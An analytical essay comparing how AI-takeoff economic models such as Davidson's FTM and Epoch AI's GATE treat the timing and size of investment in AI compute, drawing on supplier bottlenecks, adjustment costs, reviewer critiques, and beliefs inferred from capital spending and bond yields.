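The turbine makers have a particular reason for caution. They expanded greatly in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to soar. It didn't, and the excess capacity almost bankrupted them. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* describes such companies as "not AGI pilled", meaning their managers do not plan around the arrival of AGI. This description is closer to direct evidence of a later wake-up, but it is the judgement of two outside observers.

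The timing of TSMC's investment fits a delay of two or three years. Buyers' capital expenditure began rising rapidly in 2023. Nvidia's 2025 earnings of about $100 billion could have paid for three years of TSMC's investment, which therefore averaged at most about $33 billion a year. The midpoint of TSMC's range for 2026 investment is over 60% above that figure.

Government commitments don't follow the same order. The US passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, in August 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Congress was responding mainly to pandemic shortages and US dependence on Taiwan. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners promised for Stargate at the White House in January 2025 was private money. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", about 6% of what the four big buyers spent that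 year.

Governments acted early on chips, for reasons that had little to do with what AI could automate, and committed much smaller sums than companies did to AI itself. No automation threshold can reproduce both the early timing and the smaller sums. A modeller could add chip subsidies on a chosen date, as a response to a crisis, and reserve a later automation threshold, such as 15% or 20%, for public spending on a wartime scale.

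### When the slowest supplier sets the pace

A working data centre needs chips, memory, buildings, electricity and people to connect them. If it needs these inputs in fixed proportions, the capacity that companies can switch on is:

capacity = min(x₁/c₁, x₂/c₂, …, xₙ/cₙ)

Here xᵢ is the supply of input *i* and cᵢ is the amount of that input required per unit of capacity. Once one input runs short, growth in the others adds no capacity.

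Spare capacity postpones the shortage. Suppose there is enough power equipment for 50% more data centres than the chip supply allows. Chip makers have woken up and increase output at 22% a year, while makers of power equipment still grow at 6%. The spare equipment lasts ln(1.5)/(0.22 − 0.06), or 2.5 years. After that, AI capacity grows at 6% a year, even though laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers are all investing as fast as they can.

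American data centres had this kind of reserve. For two decades, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, their builders reused power infrastructure from closed factories. The first data centre Google operated was across from a former aluminium plant. Companies now build at a scale that requires new equipment, and connecting a large new source of electricity to the grid takes over five years.

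Supplier delays have already slowed one buyer's spending slightly. Fitzgerald reports that in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, or 3%, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries".

The strongest objection to the fixed-proportions argument is that buyers who have woken up can pay their suppliers to act as if they had too. Power generation makes up only about 7% of a data centre's cost. The three big turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from about 100 gigawatts of turbines. If cloud companies paid twice as much, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' capital spending. Delay is expensive for the buyers, because chips lose their value in about three years whether or not there is power to run them.

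This objection is strongest where spending more can speed things up. A company can generate its own electricity instead of waiting for the grid, and can guarantee a supplier's profits on a new factory. Skilled labour is harder to expand quickly. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had over 5,000 workers. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts would require about 417,000, while the whole US has about 800,000 electricians. Davidson takes a middle position, that high demand draws more people into a field but past a certain point training time limits growth.

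The slowest supplier can also differ between countries. In the US in 2025, the main worries were power and labour. China was expanding its electricity supply more than ten times as fast as the US, but a shortage of domestically made high-bandwidth memory was limiting its output of AI chips. A worldwide model with one growth rate for computation averages over these differences.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2 Transition Dynamics* models a related constraint, which is how quickly the US economy could shift to the mix of industries that grows fastest. In the model, a planner decides where to invest, and the best long-run strategy is to build up that mix first and switch to the desired products later. The modeled economy shifts quickly, but the planner doesn't have to persuade cautious companies, such as turbine makers. Staggered recognition would make the real transition slower.

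A user of the FTM can approximate a shortage by matching the trigger and growth rates for world spending on computation to those of the slowest supplier that money can't speed up. The user can keep an earlier trigger for the training share and software research.

### What the extra parameters cost

Wake-up changes five kinds of spending in the FTM: world spending on computation, the training share, hardware research, software research and the computing capacity that runs AI researchers. Staggering the changes requires five triggers instead of one. If each kind of spending also has its own ramp and jump, the user has to choose 15 values and decide whether the ramps are linear.

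The shape of the ramp matters as much as the choice between a ramp and a switch. In the worked example, the weight could just as plausibly rise in proportion to the logarithm of automation, so that going from 2% to 4% counts as much as going from 4% to 8%. Spending after five years is then 2.02 times its starting level, compared with 1.78 for the straight ramp, and the switch falls between them at 1.95.

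An analyst who knew only the total rise in past spending could not tell a ramp from a switch. A ramp from 2% to 15% with a final growth rate of 27% gives the same 1.95-fold rise over five years as a switch at 6% with a final rate of 22%. Over the following ten years, spending would grow 15-fold with the ramp and 9-fold with the switch. Yearly data would help, but only if the analyst also knew how much AI could automate in each year.

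The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* worried more generally that the functional forms in Davidson's model "could just be completely off". Adding parameters would not fix that, and a model that can fit any history is harder to prove wrong. The reviewer suggested looking for the earliest predictions, from around 2027, that are both surprising and testable. A version with two triggers, one for buyers and one for suppliers, makes such a prediction. Investment in chip factories and power equipment should speed up sharply within a few years of the buyers' surge, and shortages should limit capacity growth until then. If suppliers' investment stays low but capacity keeps growing quickly, the second trigger is unnecessary.

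Two triggers are a reasonable limit for most users, since the evidence from 2024 to 2026 shows a difference between buyers and suppliers but gives little information about finer divisions. A user who wants a ramp may not need to change the code. Running the model many times with triggers drawn uniformly between 2% and 15% gives the same average logarithm of spending as the straight ramp, as long as spending doesn't affect the path of automation. In the FTM it does, so the match is only approximate. Each run still switches abruptly, so the results will be more spread out than with a ramp.

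## Replacing the switch with investors who choose how much to spend

With a ramp or staggered triggers, the modeller still sets how fast spending grows, and the model doesn't include investors' reasons for spending. Davidson considered this a significant weakness of the FTM. For example, AI companies might capture so little of the value they create that they can't finance training runs much above $5 billion, even after wake-up, and the FTM wouldn't account for this.

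A model can instead derive spending from expected returns, as Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) does. Investors in such a model keep adding money until the last dollar brings just enough future benefit to justify giving it up now. The user has to specify what AI will be worth, how much investors know about it and who gets the benefit, rather than entering growth rates for spending.

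### What GATE maximises

A single imaginary decision-maker, which economists call a social planner, runs the whole world economy in GATE. The planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips and data centres, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The goal, as the *GATE* paper defines it, is to maximise the total of:

e^(−(β − n)t) × [c(t)^(1−η) − 1] / (1 − η)

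over all future times t. Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future (5% a year by default), and n is population growth (0.25%). The parameter η, set to 1.45, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar counts for only 37% as much as before.

The planner therefore has two reasons to let people consume now: the future counts for less, and people will be richer then anyway. Investment in AI has to overcome both. It pays off through the following chain:

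1. Spending on chips adds computing capacity, while spending on research makes new chips better and software more efficient. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware only helps with new purchases.
2. The planner splits effective compute between training AI and running it.
3. The size of the largest training run determines the share of tasks AI can automate. By default, the share stays at its starting level of about 10% until the run reaches roughly 10^30.5 FLOP. It then rises by about 15 percentage points per OOM and reaches 100% at 10^36.5.
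4. The computing capacity left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do the automated tasks. Human workers move to the remaining tasks, which limit output because the economy needs some of every task.
5. Higher output gives the planner more to invest.

GATE's starting level of 10% is not comparable with Davidson's estimate of less than 1% for 2023, because it comes from the share of world output spent on running computers and because GATE's tasks include physical work. If someone copied the FTM's 6% trigger into GATE, the model would be past it before the first step.

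### What adjustment costs do

Chip production can't expand overnight, so GATE charges more for computing capacity the faster the planner adds it. Let x be the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The cost, relative to a world where expansion is frictionless, is:

[(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] / (χ × a × x)

Epoch AI sets *a* to 2 years, based on how long chip factories take to build. It sets the exponent χ to 4 but uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital. The table applies the formula with these defaults. Computing hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year, so the stock grows by less than the planner adds.

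| Capacity added in a year | Net growth of the stock | Cost relative to frictionless expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 20% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 70% | 10 times |
| 200% | 170% | 39 times |

With GATE's default starting values, spending $200 billion a year adds capacity equal to about 130% of the existing stock. Spending $25 trillion on hardware alone would add about 545%, so the planner would pay 125 times as much for only about four times as much new capacity.

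This friction replaces the growth rates that a user of the FTM has to choose. Davidson assumed that chip supply grows at 22% after wake-up, whereas GATE's planner weighs the rising cost of faster growth against the benefit of earlier automation. The exponent of 4 is a guess, though. Epoch AI chose its range of 3 to 5 mainly because chip factories seem harder to expand than other kinds of capital.

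### Why the planner would spend $25 trillion

In GATE's default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI compares this with announced projects such as Stargate, which were worth around $500 billion.

The figure is so large because full automation would replace the work of everyone in the world. Workers earn about $50 trillion a year in total, and AI that could do all their work would produce at least that much value. Suppose full automation is ten years away and extra investment could bring it forward by one year. That would add a year of this value, or $50 trillion, which is worth about $30 trillion today when discounted at 5% for ten years. An investor who could capture all of it would therefore be willing to pay $25 trillion to get full automation a year earlier.

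This arithmetic leaves out two effects that GATE includes. Extra consumption is worth less to people who are already rich, which would lower the figure. Digital workers could multiply far beyond the number of people they replace, which would raise it.

The result is unreliable as a forecast of spending, because the same default simulation has world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI considers extremely unlikely. An earlier post launching *GATE* called it unrealistic to immediately assign 20% of world output to AI. It attributed such results partly to the assumption that software alone can replace people in every task, when physical work would also need robots.

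### Full foresight as wake-up on the first day

GATE has no wake-up parameter because, by default, its planner knows from the start that AI will eventually automate every task and how much effective compute each task requires.

Because of this knowledge, the planner invests a quarter of world output in the first year, long before AI pays off. The largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Letting AI think for longer can make up for at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the run still has to grow about 200-fold before AI can automate any new task.

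In the FTM's terms, GATE combines a trigger below the present level of automation with an immediate jump in spending. The equivalent jump is about fourfold, rather than 125-fold, because dollars in the FTM represent quantities of hardware and most of GATE's extra money goes on adjustment costs. If spending grows at 6% a year before wake-up and 22% a year after it, a fourfold jump has the same long-run effect as waking up about nine years earlier.

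GATE therefore can't be used to estimate when wake-up happens. According to Epoch AI's documentation, its first-year investment can differ greatly from actual spending. This is because the model calculates the best investment plan without starting from what investors are doing. To get realistic spending in the first few years, users have to impose it from outside the model.

### How GATE handles investors' doubts

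The model can optionally make the planner uncertain about how far automation can go. The user lists several possible ceilings, such as 50%, 80% and 100% of tasks, and gives each a probability. The planner chooses the plan with the best average result and revises it whenever AI passes one of the ceilings.

In the documentation's example, investors start with a 50% probability that AI can automate at most half of all tasks, a 30% probability that the ceiling is 80%, and a 20% probability that AI can automate everything. Once AI has automated more than half, they rule out the lowest ceiling. In the documentation, they divide its probability equally between the other two possibilities, which gives 55% and 45%. In the GATE paper, they scale up the remaining probabilities in proportion, which gives 60% and 40%. The GATE paper's method is the standard rule for updating beliefs. Users whose results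 depend on this step would need to check which method the software applies.

Investors change their plan each time AI passes a ceiling they had thought possible. For example, an investor who gives equal odds to ceilings of 30% and 100% becomes certain of full automation when AI passes 30%. A user could imitate a late wake-up by putting most of the probability on a ceiling just above the starting 10%. Several closely spaced ceilings would produce something like a gradual ramp.

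The planner is uncertain about fewer things than real investors are. It knows exactly how much effective compute each level of automation needs, up to the ceiling. News about the ceilings is always good, because in GATE the highest ceiling on the list is always the true one. A real investor might spend heavily and then find that progress has stopped, but GATE's planner never learns that a lower ceiling was correct.

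Even large doubts about automation leave the model's investment far above actual levels. Epoch AI ran the model with equal odds on automation ceilings of 30% and 100%, and also had the planner treat research as a tenth as effective, to represent benefits that go to competitors. Investment in 2025 fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The research change had almost no effect on its own, so most of the fall came from the doubts about automation.

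### Two ways to read the gap

The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending could mean that the world had not yet recognised AI's value. If so, the gap shows how much wake-up could raise spending. Epoch AI points out that if the result is even roughly right, current AI investment is too cautious, although many people call it a bubble.

Spending has since moved in that direction, but Epoch AI's later estimate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026 is still 4% of GATE's $25 trillion. If real spending kept growing at its recent rate of 68% a year (an instantaneous rate of 52%), it would reach GATE's figure in about six years. Judging by past surges, such fast growth is unlikely to last that long.

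The other reading is that investors had good reasons to invest less that the model leaves out. The planner counts every benefit to every consumer, while a company gets only what customers pay, and competition could leave most of the $50 trillion with those customers. Investors might also expect governments to restrict AI or tax its profits heavily, and they might know something about the cost of physical automation that GATE doesn't include.

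Adjustment costs can't explain the gap, at least at Epoch AI's settings, because the $25 trillion figure already includes them. Doubts about full automation explain only part of it. The strongest remaining candidate on this side is the difficulty of capturing returns. GATE represents this poorly because its reduction in research benefits covers knowledge that leaks to competitors, but not the savings that customers keep when AI does a task cheaply.

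Epoch AI takes a position between the two readings. It found no single explanation for the gap and listed both economic reasons and human habits, such as expecting normal conditions to continue. It concluded that people should move somewhat towards thinking current investment is too low, but should also consider the harm AI development might do.

The order in which investment and revenue arrive is a partial test of why investors held back. If they were slow to recognise AI's value, impressive new systems should attract money before they earn much, whereas investors who doubt that they can capture the returns should wait for revenue before spending. Much of the debt financing for Anthropic's data centres came before its revenue jumped in 2026, which fits slow recognition. But lenders may have relied on contracts with large technology companies, so this case is weak evidence about what they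 thought of AI.

### What the reviewers objected to

Epoch AI published two reviews of GATE, and they disagree about whether the model goes too far or not far enough.

The economist Ben Golub recommended publication but pointed out that a market would invest differently from a planner. The two would invest alike if markets were sufficiently complete and inventors were paid for all the benefits of their research. Since these conditions don't hold, Golub wanted the model to include "wedges", which are taxes, subsidies and other forces that push investors away from the planner's choice.

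Some of these forces increase spending. Companies in a winner-take-all race may overinvest to secure a monopoly, so the race acts like a subsidy. Golub also doubted that the world does too little AI research once one counts the dangers, since developers don't bear those risks either. The best level of spending for society could then be much less than $25 trillion, even if private investors would profit from spending more.

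Golub's main technical criticism was that a single fixed number determines how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back output, even though the way people and AI work together will probably change as AI improves. For example, an AI that begins as an expert's assistant might later supervise the expert. Golub also called some assumptions about adjustment costs and running costs controversial.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a reviewer who follows AI forecasting praised how GATE models AI earnings funding more chip factories. The reviewer mainly objected that the model in effect leaves out superhuman AI, which might do research much faster than people or find new ways to build factories. Even GATE's most aggressive preset produced a slower takeoff than the reviewer's median forecast. The reviewer spent about three hours on the paper and skipped parts of it, so some of these points are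 questions rather than firm conclusions.

The same review noted that GATE has no separate category for research experiments, although laboratories use more compute for experiments than for training. A planner who also had to pay for experiments would get less automation from each dollar. Leaving them out therefore makes the return on investment look too high, while leaving out superhuman AI makes it look too low.

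### Projecting spending without a trigger or an investor

Other forecasts don't model what investors know. Bio Anchors assumed that spending would rise on a fixed schedule, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates current trends, including those in investment and computing.

The AI Futures Project's timelines model of December 2025 takes this approach for a single leading AI company. It starts from projections of the company's computing capacity and staff, which don't depend on what AI can do in the model. AI progress speeds up in the model because AI takes over coding and research, not because investors put in more money. A user who expects a surge of investment in 2028 has to add it to the projections by hand.

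The developers also assumed how computing is divided between experiments, training and running AI. They considered letting the company choose the best division but found "best" hard to define. A company that wanted the most capable system at the end of the year would use all its computing for experiments at first, then switch it all to training on a particular date. Real companies don't behave like that, and the plan would change with the deadline. GATE avoids the problem by maximising consumption over all future years, although no AI company has that goal.

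Projections work well over a few years because data centres under construction and chip orders already determine much of the near-term supply. They also don't require an estimate of the share of tasks AI can automate. Over longer periods, the fixed path becomes a weakness because faster AI progress doesn't increase spending, which is also a weakness of Bio Anchors.

### Inferring beliefs from capital spending

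An analyst can infer what investors believe from how much they spend, instead of assuming their beliefs and calculating the spending. Wachter and Wachter do this with the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figure comes mostly from company forecasts, and the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate.

| Year | Combined capital expenditure ($ billion) | Change from the previous year |
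|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | – |
| 2023 | 150 | −3% |
| 2024 | 226 | +51% |
| 2025 | 381 | +69% |
| 2026 | 755 | +98% |
| 2027 | 1,090 | +44% |

Based on yearly totals, these buyers' spending began growing faster in 2024, though part of the weakness in 2023 came from Amazon, whose capital spending also covers warehouses and deliveries.

The method assumes that companies don't knowingly invest at a loss. If AI becomes m times as productive, a company that wants to maximise its value will want m times as much AI capital. Wachter and Wachter estimate the capital in place before the boom at $620 billion, which is the amount that $155 billion a year can maintain if a quarter of it wears out annually. The companies then spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, partly to expand and partly to replace old equipment. The productivity multiple that justifies this is:

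m = (2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The managers are therefore spending as if the AI sector had become 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter put the sector's output before the boom at about $870 billion a year, so this implies an increase of roughly $1.5 trillion, half of the $3 trillion that 6% of tasks is worth. The comparison is loose, since the first figure is output that companies expect and the second is potential value at 2020 wages. Still, it suggests that spending on this scale doesn't require anyone to believe in full automation.

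The estimate depends heavily on 2027, for which none of the five companies has issued formal guidance. Applying the same method to 2024–2026 alone gives a multiple of about 2.0. The estimate also varies by company, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

Wachter and Wachter give two reasons why spending may overstate AI's true value. Managers may be caught up in a bubble, as they were in the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Several companies may also be building for the same customers, with expected market shares that add up to more than the whole market. Cautious managers or companies protecting a monopoly would instead make spending understate AI's value. A bubble matters less for setting a wake-up parameter, because the parameter concerns what investors believe, not whether they are right.

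The study's more dramatic scenarios are based on assumptions rather than the spending data. It assumes a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. Depending on how many of these booms occur, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. For later years, the study infers a 4% annual chance of a boom from share prices, which seem to imply long-run dividend growth of about 7% a year.

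### Inferring beliefs from interest rates

Spending reveals the beliefs of a few companies, while bond prices reflect those of investors in general. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why AI should affect interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die in a catastrophe. Both groups will lend only at a higher rate. In the simplest version, leaving out uncertainty:

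real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly probability of catastrophe

The parameter γ, like η in GATE, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If γ is 2 and investors raise their forecast of yearly growth from 2% to 10%, the real interest rate should rise by 16 percentage points.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a forum post, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. The second possibility is another form of wake-up, in which investors have yet to correct their mistake.

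Low interest rates are compatible with investors taking AI very seriously. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or leave them without work may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth of about 7% raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level. They measured US government bond yields around the dates of 30 major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they compared these changes with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years.

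The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. That makes a connection with AI more believable, but the simple formula predicts a rise. Taken literally, the formula implies that each release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd for investors to expect slower growth after good news about AI.

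In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron question that reading. AI growth might instead improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Yields might also fall if AI moves income towards wealthy people who save much of it, or threatens the incomes of people who buy bonds. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that their data can't show which explanation is right.

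The evidence is useful to modellers because it shows that investors in one of the world's largest markets respond to AI releases at all. They responded to many releases over three years, which looks more like gradual recognition than a single awakening. But bond yields don't show how much these investors would spend on chips, so modellers can't use them to set a growth rate in the FTM. Nor can they use the evidence directly in GATE, which has no interest rates. Epoch AI lists adding markets and prices to GATE as future work, partly because forward-looking prices would allow an early test of the model.

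### Which approach to use

| Approach | Best suited to | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, as in the FTM | Testing how the timing of recognition affects arrival dates | Growth rates on both sides of the trigger, and an estimate of current automation |
| Investor who optimises, as in GATE | Testing how beliefs, taxes or construction costs affect investment | The value of automation, the cost of expanding chip supply, investors' beliefs and the share of benefits they capture |
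| Projected spending, as in the AI Futures model | Forecasts of a few years | Company budgets, chip orders and data centres under construction |
| Beliefs inferred from markets | Checking whether investors have already woken up | Capital expenditure, bond yields, share prices and a model connecting them to AI |

A forecaster who expects full automation by about 2030 doesn't need a theory of investment, because companies have already committed much of the money. Projections are the simplest choice, and the forecaster can use the inferred beliefs to check how long companies are likely to keep spending.

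For forecasts that run into the 2030s or beyond, the FTM's growth rates are easier to compare with history than GATE's assumptions are. GATE can still help users set the FTM's spending ceiling. Davidson capped spending on computation at 10% of world output, while GATE's planner starts at 15%, which also includes research, even with doubts about automation. A user therefore has a reason to raise Davidson's ceiling if they believe investors will capture most of AI's value, and to lower it if they expect customers to keep most of it.
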